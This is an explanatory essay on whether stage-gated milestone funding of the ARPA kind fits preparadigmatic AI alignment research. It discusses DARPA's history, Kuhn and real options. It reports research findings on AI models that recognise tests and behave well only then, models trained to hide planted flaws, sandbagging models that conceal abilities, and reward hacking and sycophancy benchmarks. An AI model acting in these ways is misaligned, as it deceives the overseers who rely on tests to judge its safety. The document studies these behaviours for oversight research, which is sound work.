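# Whether stage-gated milestone funding suits preparadigmatic AI alignment research

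## Staged funding and the state of alignment research

Stage-gated funding pays for research in instalments. A funder and a research team agree on milestones, results the team undertakes to reach by certain dates, and the funder releases money for one stage at a time. At a review between stages, called a stage gate, the funder decides whether to continue the project as planned, change it or end it. Among public research funders, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the best known for this practice. The Department of Defense set up the agency in 1958 under the name ARPA.

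AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Part of its funding now comes from agencies modelled on ARPA, including the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Some argue that the ARPA model works only where a funder can track progress with numbers, which is not possible in many parts of alignment research. Others argue that a funder can adapt the model's targets, milestones and reviews to research that lacks such numbers. Which view is right depends largely on how strict the gates at these agencies have been in practice, and on how far alignment researchers agree on what a good result looks like.

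### The four elements of the ARPA model

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) base their account of the model in *Funding Breakthrough Research* on DARPA and its younger counterpart at the US Department of Energy, ARPA-E. All four authors had worked on a National Academies review of ARPA-E. They identify four elements that the two agencies share.

The first is a flexible organisation. Both agencies report to the top of their departments, have few layers of management, hire outside the usual civil service rules and can write unusual contracts. Programme managers come from universities, companies or other parts of government and typically leave after three to five years. This turnover brings in new ideas but also weakens accountability, because the failure of a programme need not affect the manager's next job.

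Second, the manager designs the programme. A new manager looks for an unmet need, talks to researchers and industry, and pitches a programme to the agency's leaders. At ARPA-E this can take 18 months of a 36-month contract, so most managers create only one. The programme often has a specific technical target. For example, applicants to the grid storage programme that ARPA-E started in 2010 had to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour to qualify.

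The manager also has discretion in choosing projects. Most public funders send proposals to expert reviewers and fund those with the best scores, a method that tends to penalise novelty. DARPA's managers can choose without outside review, while ARPA-E's managers treat reviews as advice. About half of the projects that ARPA-E funded between 2009 and 2015 had scores too low to be funded by ranking alone.

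The last element is active management. ARPA managers can change a project's budget, tasks, milestones and technical goals while the work is under way, whereas most grant-makers leave researchers alone after making an award. At ARPA-E, managers expanded budgets and timelines more often than they cut them, but they were far more likely to terminate projects that missed major milestones. Termination thus offsets some of the risk of funding disputed proposals.

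Azoulay and colleagues hypothesize that these elements reinforce each other, and that a funder who adopts only one or two will do worse than one who adopts them all. Firm evidence on the ARPA model is scarce, since a single great success can justify many failures and may take decades to appear. But if they are right, a funder who copied the milestones and reviews without also hiring managers able to judge the research would probably get worse results.

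### One project through the cycle

Suppose that a programme manager has $30 million and a target of developing a grid battery that costs less than $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage. The manager gives ten teams $3 million each over three years. One of them, at a university, wants to build its battery from a cheap iron compound.

The manager and the team agree on the milestones before any money is paid. By month 9, a coin-sized cell must keep 80% of its capacity over 500 charges. By month 18, a cell the size of a book must do the same, at a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. The stage gate is at month 18, and the team receives $1.8 million of the $3 million only if it passes. The agreement also includes a kill criterion, a finding specified in advance that would end the project. In this case, it is evidence that the compound gives off poisonous gas when it overheats.

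The team reports every three months. In its second report, it says that the membrane inside the cell keeps clogging. The manager puts the team in touch with another funded team that has a better membrane, and moves the first milestone to month 12. The team reaches it. At month 18, however, the larger cell lasts for 400 charges and the projected cost is $130.

The team has clearly missed its milestone, but the funder must still make the go/no-go decision, which is whether to continue or stop the project. A strict manager would stop it. Another might find that a faulty casing explains most of the cell's shortfall and fund the second stage with a new milestone at month 24. If the programme has a down-selection, in which perhaps four of ten teams pass the gate, the decision also depends on how the other nine teams have done. If the manager stops the project, the remaining $1.8 million becomes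 available for stronger teams.

### Loose and strict periods at DARPA

DARPA has not always run projects this way. Azoulay and colleagues write that in the 1960s and the 1990s the agency issued broad calls for proposals and bet on the right people. According to Fuchs, in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer who became director in 1961, valued scientific merit above immediate military use and relied on his office directors and programme managers to run the research. In a passage reproduced by the Good Science Project, the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman write that managers in the computing office of the 1960s and 1970s often contacted researchers directly to ask for proposals.

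The Vietnam War pushed DARPA towards military results. George Heilmeier, director from 1975 to 1977, made every proposal answer six questions. Three were about the limits of current practice, the state of the technology and what was new in the idea. The other three were about tracking the research: how success would be measured, what the milestones and "mid-term exams" would be, and how he could tell that the team was making progress.

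By the 1990s managers had wide latitude again. One told Fuchs how he came to fund work on silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. A researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed him a graph with two data points. The manager asked for a third, received it the next day and sent a little seed money. He also gave about $2 million to an IBM researcher pursuing the same effect. Chipmakers later adopted the material for mainstream production. The manager described no stage gate, though he did ask for the third data point before paying.

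Tony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, returned to Heilmeier's approach and took it further. He tied money to go/no-go reviews, typically six to nine months apart, and a team that missed its agreed result could lose its project. In *Dr. Tony Tether*, a 2007 DARPA interview, he recalled that his predecessor had left much of the control to the technical offices, and that he took the allocation of funds back into the director's office. The share of DARPA's money that went to university researchers fell by nearly half while the total stayed level, and computer scientists complained loudly that the old DARPA was gone.

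Their complaint is weak evidence against strict gates themselves, because Tether also made other changes, each of which could have driven academics away. He classified more of the research, restricted the participation of foreign citizens and often required universities to join teams with large companies. Fuchs, who interviewed more than fifty people about one of DARPA's technical offices, found that its managers kept connecting researchers and vouching for new directions, although established companies played a larger role after 2001.

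DARPA required quarterly reports in both its loose and strict periods, so regular reporting is more essential to the model than hard gates are. An objection to six-month go/no-go reviews in alignment research therefore applies to Heilmeier's and Tether's version of the model but not to Ruina's. A funder who followed Ruina would be using the ARPA model but would hardly be using stage gates, and so could not cite the successes of the 1960s as evidence for stage gates.

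### What alignment researchers do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says alignment researchers look for ways to make AI act as people intend without causing harm, and to ensure that people can supervise and correct it. The Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI launched in 2025, says this work is needed because today's methods of training and controlling AI are probably insufficient for more powerful systems.

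Some alignment research tests existing models. When the AI company Anthropic ran its alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%, though the subtraction only partly corrected for the effect.

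Other researchers study oversight, particularly how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. In one proposal, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. According to *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 research agenda of the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, most work on such schemes has been theoretical, but models are now capable enough for meaningful experiments.

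A third line of work, agent foundations, is closer to mathematics and philosophy. Researchers try to define precisely what it means for a system to have a goal or to be an agent, and a successful project may produce only a better definition.

### Kuhn on fields without a paradigm

The word "preparadigmatic" goes back to historian of science Thomas Kuhn's book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In one central sense of Kuhn's term, a paradigm is a scientific achievement so convincing that later researchers use it as their model of what counts as a problem and as a solution. Once a field has a paradigm, most of its members do what Kuhn called normal science, which means they solve puzzles that arise from the paradigm, using methods their colleagues accept.

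Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools compete. Each writer has to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and because nobody has settled which facts matter, all facts seem about equally relevant. Kuhn's best-known example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of its nature as important experimenters. These experimenters did careful work and made real discoveries, but they had no common standard by which one school's result would count as progress for another. Benjamin Franklin's theory, which could account for most of the known effects, gave later researchers a shared basis.

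In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn softened the contrast. He wrote that the early schools also have paradigms of a sort, and that a field gains the kind that makes puzzle-solving possible as it matures. This later version bears more directly on staged funding, because a good milestone, like a puzzle, has a solution that everyone in the field would recognise.

### The dispute over alignment

According to *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explanatory page on the work of the research group Dovetail, people in the field often apply Kuhn's term "preparadigmatic" to agent foundations, and to alignment more generally, because researchers have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. They do agree, according to the page, on a cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm.

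Work from 2026 supports describing the field as preparadigmatic, even where it does not use the word. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) show in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that "alignment" has at least three meanings. For some researchers, a system is aligned if it reliably does the task that its developers or users set. Others ask whether it worsens harmful trends in society. Still others want to prevent a future system from pursuing its own ends beyond human control. These aims can conflict. A method that makes a model state fewer falsehoods is progress for the first group, but unless it comes with specific countermeasures, researchers who fear a takeover may object that it also makes a potentially dangerous system more competent. A funder could write a clear milestone for such a project and still find that reviewers disagree about whether reaching it was desirable.

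A second difficulty is that success in alignment research is hard to measure. Developers of AI capabilities can train a model, score it on a public benchmark and try again. Alignment research is preventive, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) puts it, and succeeds if certain harms never happen. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers therefore measure proxies, quantities that stand in for the goal, and then have to judge what the results imply. Funders are uncertain too. Schmidt Sciences lists what counts as misalignment, and how to quantify it, among its open questions. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, concedes that nobody yet knows which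 approaches will last.

The case against calling the field preparadigmatic is less direct. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes an "AI Safety paradigm" that began with thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then turned their concerns into a technical agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. This is a looser use of "paradigm" than Kuhn's, since a list of problems is not yet a model solution. Reports of progress are stronger evidence. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), the alignment researcher Jan Leike argued that the problem increasingly looks solvable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly says that models are becoming more aligned on several measures as they grow more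 capable, though not fast enough for the higher stakes. If researchers can measure improvement in several respects from one model to the next, part of the field already looks like normal science. A milder objection is that alignment researchers have overrated Kuhn's framework compared with case studies of complex engineering such as the Apollo programme, even if the framework may become more useful with time.

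On this evidence, "preparadigmatic" describes agent foundations and the study of systems more capable than people, where researchers have neither common tests nor a result they all treat as a model. It fits work on present models much less well. Tests exist there, but they may measure the wrong thing, as Anthropic's did when Sonnet 4.5 scored zero. A single project can also combine both conditions. Bowkis and colleagues note that experts can reliably check a proof or the code for an experiment, yet may reasonably disagree about what the finished study implies. A funder could set a firm milestone for the proof or the code, but would still have to decide at the gate what the work was worth.

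## The argument that staged funding needs measurable progress

A funder can judge research at a gate more easily if a number settles most of the question of what it was worth. Azoulay and colleagues go further and make such numbers a condition for using the ARPA model. They give three conditions for a research area to be "ARPA-ble", meaning suited to an agency of this kind. The area must have a mission whose goals a funder can quantify and track, its technology must be at an early stage, and something in the wider economy must be keeping new technology from reaching its users.

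### The three conditions

A mission in this sense is a practical outcome, such as cheap storage for the electricity grid. A programme manager starts with that outcome and works backwards to the research it requires. This rules out basic research, which scientists pursue without a practical goal. The economist David Mowery argues that DARPA also owes its success to having a single customer, the military. Azoulay and colleagues put more weight on the clarity of the mission, because the military now accounts for only a small share of demand for many of the technologies it needs.

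They argue that a mission must not only be clear but also break down into goals and sub-goals that a funder can quantify, with measures of progress along the way. Their counterexample is the BRAIN Initiative of the US National Institutes of Health, which aims to revolutionise our understanding of the human brain. They doubt that it suits an ARPA-style agency, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain. A manager could measure how well a new electrode records from brain cells, for example, but would still not know how much closer the programme was to its overall goal.

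The condition about early technology draws on a model that Richard Foster published in 1986. A graph of a technology's performance against the research effort spent on it tends to form a stretched S. At first, a lot of effort brings little improvement. Then the curve steepens and extra effort brings the most improvement, until the technology nears its limits and the curve flattens again. A radical breakthrough starts a new curve. Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model works best near the start of a curve, where a technology exists and could improve greatly but few people have explored it. Such a project may need new science, though understanding is not its purpose.

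The usual case for public research funding is that companies underinvest in research because they cannot capture all of its benefits. Azoulay and colleagues also look for an obstacle between the laboratory and the market. A new energy technology may need a lot of capital for its first demonstration plant and must compete with established suppliers as soon as it goes on sale. Pharmaceutical start-ups have an easier path because larger firms routinely buy them after the early clinical trials. The ARPA model therefore has more to offer in energy than in drugs.

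DARPA's early history fits poorly with the requirement for trackable measures. In the 1960s, when the agency had few hard gates, it started ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Its manager, Robert Taylor, gave the contract to a team that included Bolt, Beranek and Newman instead of to the defence company Raytheon, in the end because he thought the team was a better cultural fit. Azoulay and colleagues treat this period as part of the ARPA model's record, so the model cannot always need a number. ARPANET did have a plain test, though, in whether distant computers could exchange messages. The requirement is more convincing for gates, because a manager who stops projects every year needs some way to tell the good ones from the bad before they are finished. Azoulay and colleagues infer it from how two agencies work, and do not compare programmes that had good measures with programmes that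 lacked them.

### One number in a battery programme

GRIDS, ARPA-E's grid storage programme, shows how useful a single numerical target can be to a funder. When the agency turned to grid storage, utilities had installed so few batteries that cost data were sparse and highly variable. According to ARPA-E's *The First Seven Years* (2016), the agency used the estimates available in 2010 for two existing types of battery to judge that costs had to fall about ten-fold before storage could transform the grid. It set a target investment cost of less than $100 per kilowatt-hour. ARPA-E's *GRIDS* (2012), a short programme sheet, lists 12 projects sharing $27.7 million.

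The figure first helped select projects, since applicants had to show on paper how their design could reach it. A manager could compare projects as different as a flywheel and a zinc battery by their projected costs. The figure was also the basis for milestones. If a battery's electrodes and electrolyte already come to $60 per kilowatt-hour, the team has $40 left for everything else, and the manager can ask for a cheaper membrane by a certain month. Finally, the figure can justify stopping a project. A team whose projected cost is stuck at $300 may still believe in its chemistry, but it accepted the target in its application, so it can hardly call the decision arbitrary.

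ARPA-E reports that its most successful grid battery projects went on to show the potential for battery packs costing $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues add that this threshold became the industry's cost benchmark.

Even so, $100 per kilowatt-hour was only a proxy for useful storage, because it left out how long a battery lasts. Ignoring interest, maintenance and energy losses, a battery at that price costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour delivered if it survives 500 charges, and 2 cents if it survives 5,000. ARPA-E's *DAYS Program Overview* describes a later storage programme that set its target at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour per cycle and counted operating costs and losses as well as capital. ARPA-E could revise its measure because everyone agreed on what the battery was for.

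### Puzzles with assured solutions

Setting a dated milestone assumes that the result is possible. *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, the fourth chapter of Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, argues that researchers get this confidence from a paradigm, which gives their field a way to choose problems they can assume have solutions. Kuhn compares these problems to jigsaw puzzles. A puzzle made of pieces picked at random from two boxes probably has no solution, and failing to solve it is no measure of anyone's skill. Kuhn thought that many of the most pressing problems, such as curing cancer or achieving a lasting peace, might also have no solution.

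At a stage gate, a funder has to judge why a project missed its milestone. Within a paradigm, Kuhn writes, a project that misses the expected range of results usually reflects on the scientist and not on nature. The funder can then move the money to a better team. Without a paradigm, the team could be weak, but it could also have chosen the wrong method, or the problem could have no solution in the form the funder posed it, and replacing the team would not help in either of those last two cases.

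A puzzle also needs rules for what counts as a solution. A child who arranges jigsaw pieces into a pretty picture has not solved the jigsaw. Likewise, someone who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths of light must use optical theory to show that its readings are wavelengths, or colleagues may conclude that it has measured nothing. A number in a milestone is therefore not enough unless the field has reason to believe that it measures what the funder wants.

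Kuhn's own example shows that researchers with a paradigm can know a solution exists without knowing when they will find it. Astronomers tried and failed for decades to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750 one of them found how to apply the existing laws successfully. A funder with a five-year deadline would have stopped every team before then, so even mature science only partly supports milestones with dates.

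Kuhn's argument is also a weaker objection to funding a large mission in stages than it first appears. Curing cancer may not be a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, but finding out whether a particular drug shrinks a particular tumour is one, and drug companies fund that research in stages. A funder needs a supply of solvable puzzles whose solutions bear on the mission.

### Why projects with shifting aims survive

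Azoulay and colleagues justify active management partly by the theory of real options. A real option is an investment that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later. In the earlier example, ten battery teams have $3 million each, of which $1.8 million depends on passing the gate. The programme costs $19.2 million if the manager continues four teams, but $30 million if the manager continues all ten, the same as if there had been no gate.

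Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that paying in instalments gives a company flexibility only if it is actually able to abandon projects. Abandoning a financial option is easy because the market shows what it is worth, the holder cannot influence the price, and the option expires on a fixed date. A research project has none of these features. The team's own work changes what the project is worth, and each result suggests new things to try.

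They call the consequence the "impossibility of proving failure". A company can demonstrate a working technology but cannot prove that one will never work. A missed milestone shows only that this team did not succeed with the money and time it had. The team can ask for another year, or propose another method or a different use for what it has built. The more freedom it has to change its technical aims and intended market, the harder it is to say when the project is over.

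People inside an organisation also want different things. An executive with many projects loses little by stopping one, but the manager of that project may lose a career. A poor project can also survive without anyone being irrational. Once a company has spent $2 million of a $3 million budget, finishing makes sense if the result is likely to be worth more than the remaining $1 million, even if the whole project was never worth $3 million. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, calls this kind of process "rational escalation". At one technology firm, Adner and Levinthal heard managers speak of a "death row" of projects that the company had formally marked for termination but kept reprieving.

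Their remedy is to narrow projects artificially, with milestones, strict deadlines and a fixed market. The company may then throw away discoveries it did not plan for. One of ARPA-E's own projects shows how much can be lost this way. In 2009 the agency gave $3 million to the company Phononic to develop devices that turn waste heat into electricity or use electricity to cool. Phononic met its goals for depositing thin layers of material and for low electrical resistance at the contacts. It aimed to double the performance of existing devices but only matched it, though in much smaller devices. It then concentrated on cooling because the market looked better. By 2016 it had raised $75 million and was selling coolers for fibre optics and hospital refrigerators. A funder who looked only at the targets for device performance would have counted the project a failure. However, ARPA-E chose the project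 for a booklet of promising outcomes, so it is little evidence of how often a change of aim succeeds.

Adner and Levinthal argued in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that a company cannot have both efficient abandonment and open-ended discovery, in reply to scholars who treated the problem as one of implementation. They expected organisations that actually use real options to abandon projects earlier and more often than others. ARPA-E provides a partial test. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the agency had cancelled 25 of its 484 projects, which was 5% of the total and 11% of those that had ended, as roughly half were still running. In electricity storage, where cost targets were unusually clear, it had cancelled 5 of 63 projects, or 15% of those that had ended. Five cancellations are too few to show that clear targets make stopping easier, and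 the committee found no obvious pattern among them.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found in the agency's internal data that budgets and timelines changed more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. A public funder can therefore use its option to abandon a project, at least where it has technical targets to judge by. An ARPA manager is also better placed to do so than the project managers Adner and Levinthal describe, because an ARPA manager oversees many teams and can stop one without ending the programme.

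### Frictions and early technology in alignment

None of these authors discusses alignment, so applying their ideas to it goes beyond what they claimed. Azoulay and colleagues wrote about energy and defence, Adner and Levinthal about companies, and Kuhn mostly about physics and chemistry.

Alignment research partly meets the condition about frictions. A method that prevents an AI system from escaping human control is like national defence in that it benefits everyone, including the users of competing models, so the company that paid for it captures little of its value. By contrast, when a method makes a model follow instructions more reliably, customers notice, and the developer can use the method in its next model. That work has a short path to market and needs an ARPA-style agency less. It is also the easiest to measure, because users can report whether the model did what they asked. The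 conditions of Azoulay and colleagues are therefore hard to meet together in alignment, because good measures are likely to be scarce where private companies have the least reason to pay for research.

Alignment's youth appears to be an advantage on the S-curve. Azoulay and colleagues want technologies that few people have explored, and a field without a paradigm probably has many of them. A fair example is debate between AI models before a weaker judge, which was mostly theory until recently. Agent foundations fits less well because a project to define agency seeks understanding for its own sake or for later use, and there is not yet a technology whose performance could improve.

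Early on the curve, effort brings little improvement, so a promising method and a dead end can show equally little progress for several years, and strict gates would stop both. A funder also cannot draw the curve without a measure of performance, which is its vertical axis. The field's early stage is therefore a reason to accept risk when selecting alignment projects, but it doesn't help a manager decide which of them to stop.

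### A mission without an agreed number

Of the requirements for staged funding, alignment research fits the demand for quantifiable goals worst. The field has a mission but no numerical target like $100 per kilowatt-hour for energy storage, partly because researchers disagree about the mission itself, as Jha and colleagues found. A flywheel team and a battery team could accept the same cost target while disagreeing about nearly everything else, but two alignment teams with different ideas of the mission may not accept the same test.

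This disagreement also makes alignment projects hard to stop, in the way that Adner and Levinthal describe. Suppose a team builds a detector for when a model is deceiving its users, and the detector fails the agreed test. The team can say that the method will work on the next, more capable model. It can also say that the detector catches ordinary factual errors, which is progress on a different meaning of alignment. Either claim might be true. Each new generation of models gives the team another technical setting to try, and each meaning of "alignment" acts as another market.

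Kuhn's point applies most strongly to the supervision of systems far more capable than people. Nobody knows whether a reliable method exists, so a team that fails to find one by month 18 may have been working on a problem with no solution. For narrower tasks, researchers can be more confident that a solution exists. A team can commit to proving a theorem under stated assumptions, or to building software that reproduces a known failure in an existing model, and other researchers will largely agree on whether it has succeeded. A funder can already set milestones for such tasks, but there is no agreed account of how far completing them advances the mission. The same gap led Azoulay and colleagues to doubt the BRAIN Initiative's fit.

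One could reply that alignment has not been measured yet but could be. In an example from Kuhn's chapter, physicists recorded peaks in the scattering of electrons that at first had no apparent significance. The peaks became measurements of the electron's wavelength only after a theory predicted that matter behaves like a wave and researchers redesigned the apparatus to test it. GRIDS began with poor data too. If alignment is in a similar position, a funder could reasonably make the search for a measure the first stage of a programme.

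The comparison with GRIDS is imperfect because dollars and kilowatt-hours were already established units in 2010, and only the data were missing. In much of alignment, researchers would also have to work out what to measure. The reply also shares the weakness that Adner and Levinthal found in research projects generally. Nobody can prove that a measure will never appear, so a team looking for one can always ask for more time. A funder of that search would need to decide how long it may last before it begins.

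## What can be measured in alignment research, and how a field gains measures

Some alignment projects already have a score that could go into a milestone. Others have only the opinions of other researchers, so these are the projects for which a funder has to find a measure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people judge its results. Carlsmith wanted to know which alignment research people could safely hand over to AI systems, but a programme manager at a stage gate also has to tell good work from bad.

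### Scores, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith calls work "number go up" when reviewers mainly ask whether a precise metric improved. Much AI capabilities research fits this description, and so does some alignment research, such as efforts to reduce how often a model flatters its users.

Carlsmith uses "normal science" more broadly than Kuhn did, for fields such as biology and physics. Reviewers in these fields ask whether a team ran its experiment well, whether its explanation fits other data, and what that explanation predicts. He includes mathematics because people have reliable ways of checking a proof. Conceptual research is work that neither experiments nor formal methods can settle by the time somebody has to judge it. Reviewers can only think about it and argue, as they do in philosophy.

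The categories depend on how people can judge a result, however abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research. A line of work can change category, as debate between AI models did once researchers could run experiments on it. A funder could now write a milestone for debate that would have made little sense when researchers proposed the method in 2018.

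Carlsmith thinks that a lot of alignment research is normal science, and that its experiments are unusually easy to run. Researchers can inspect everything inside a model and repeat tests quickly, which biologists cannot do with a brain. Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that people make systematic errors when judging what an experiment implies about a model's alignment, so experts may agree and still be wrong. The two views are compatible, because Carlsmith is mostly describing how well reviewers can judge a single study, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry about the step from many studies to the conclusion that a model is safe. A manager reviewing one project mainly needs to judge single studies, but an agency assessing a whole programme needs to judge whether many studies together show that a model is safe.

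### Performance gap recovered

One of the clearest scores in alignment research comes from a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. Nobody can yet test directly how people would supervise systems that know more than they do, so the researchers had a small model teach a larger one. The score measures how much of the larger model's ability survives when it learns from a teacher that makes mistakes.

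The measure needs three numbers. Suppose that the small model answers 60% of test questions correctly. The large model reaches 80% if it learns from correct answers, and 70% if it learns only from the small model's answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between teacher and fully trained student that the student covers:

PGR = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means having a weak teacher did not reduce the student's performance.

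In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents. The models had to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents using Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. If a funder had seen the human result and set 0.5 as a two-year milestone, the agents would have passed it in less than a week.

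The gains only partly carried over. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not extracted a strong enough signal from the larger model, so the idea may still work there. Even so, a score of nearly 1 on two small models was a poor guide to how the method would perform on a commercial one.

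### Scores for known failures

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had more success with transfer, probably because it used several tests for each problem. It chose ten failures that public benchmarks already cover, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). AI agents proposed training methods for small open models. Each method's score was the share of "headroom" it closed, where headroom is the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, a method that raises a model's honest answers from 40% to 70% closes half of the headroom.

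Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the results, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the three results multiplied together. A method that closes 80% of the headroom on two benchmarks and none on the third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not succeed while neglecting a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

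The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the headroom. They also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In nearly all cases they did better in audits by Petri, a tool that tests a model's behaviour in simulated conversations. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. Funders should therefore name several different tests in a milestone and keep an additional one hidden until the stage gate.

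These scores exist because other researchers had already described the failures and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. An agent then has no score to optimise, and a funder has none to use as a milestone.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and another team tries to find it. The model might, for example, quietly favour Russia's interests when it discusses policy. The first team knows the right answer, which nobody has when a flaw arises by accident.

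In a 2025 game at Anthropic, three of four teams of researchers found the hidden objective. But people can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench* so that they could repeat the game with different tools. They trained 56 versions of one language model, each to have one of 14 flaws and not to confess it. In each run, the agent questioned a model and made ten guesses about its flaw. A separate AI model counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each tool.

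With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, which had another AI model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped less. A milestone could therefore require a new tool to raise the agent's success rate by a given number of percentage points.

An absolute target would be harder to justify. The average success rate across the tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the flaw and trained the model to hide it. If a team promised to find half of all planted flaws, that target could be fairly easy or nearly impossible to meet, depending on the models the team received.

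AuditBench also has no flawless models, so an auditor who always suspects something is not penalized. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed models that hide their abilities during tests with harmless decoys. Its human auditors classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could also train the models. These results come from a single game against an opposing team that was trying to win, so they are weak evidence of how often audits fail. But to judge whether a detector is usable, a funder needs to know both how often it misses flaws and how often it flags flawless models, and AuditBench reports only missed flaws.

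### Proofs and conceptual work

A machine-checked proof can be verified more conclusively than any other result in alignment research. The researcher writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The program either accepts or rejects the proof, and reviewers do not have to trust the author.

People still have to judge the theorem. Suppose a team proves that the software confining an AI agent never sends the contents of a secret file over the network. Somebody must decide whether the formal description used in the proof matches the real computer and covers everything that should count as sending. Nobody can yet write such a description for the claim that a model is aligned, because researchers have no agreed formal definition of "aligned".

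Finding such definitions is conceptual research. Carlsmith's examples include attempts to formalise what an agent is, arguments about how AI systems could become dangerous, and criticism of methods that nobody can test yet. He thinks people have a weak record of judging such work, because disagreements in philosophy and similar fields last so long. However, philosophers often agree on whether an argument is new or an objection is strong, even when they disagree about the conclusion. Reviewers of a project on agency could likewise agree that a definition handles cases that earlier ones got wrong, without agreeing that it is correct.

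Reviewers can also judge a result by how it came about. Carlsmith compares this to judging a string theory textbook by its authors' reputation and the quality of its peer review instead of checking its claims. DARPA's managers did something similar in the 1960s when they chose whom to fund based on the researchers themselves. The approach is less reliable in alignment because the field is young and has few experts with long track records.

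A funder can at least test its reviewers. Carlsmith suggests inserting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments to find out whether AI assistance helps people notice them. A programme manager could similarly give a review panel ten arguments, five of them with a planted error. If the panel found only one of the five errors, its approval of a real project would be weak evidence that the project is sound. The score would measure how well the reviewers judge conceptual work, not the quality of the work itself.

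### What a score can fail to show

A project can be measurable even if a funder can't measure its value. There are three separate questions about any score: whether people can assign it reliably, whether it tracks how safe today's models are, and whether it is evidence of how safe much more capable models would be.

Even scoring an auditing game reliably takes work, because someone has to check that the planted flaw is really there. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria, and only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour. These were smaller versions of the models behind AuditBench's main results, so the larger ones may well be better. But an auditor would still lose points for missing a flaw that the model barely has, and a funder might stop a good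 project as a result.

It is much less certain whether scores track the safety of today's models. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a June 2026 guide for university teams that want to work on AI security and control, states that results from static benchmarks "do not credibly predict real-world performance". It argues that the tests leave out the complexity of real operations and that capable agents can game tests they recognise. The guide gives no data for the claim, but the claim fits the zero rate of misbehaviour that Anthropic measured in Sonnet 4.5 and the disappointing result on Sonnet 4. The improvements that Chen and colleagues found in Petri audits are some evidence against it, but those audits are also simulations.

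The main doubt about auditing games is whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They varied the training method but kept the quirk's strength roughly equal within each group. The method still heavily affected how easily tools for reading a model's internals found the quirk. The quirk was often hardest to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's ordinary training data, which is probably closer to how real flaws arise.

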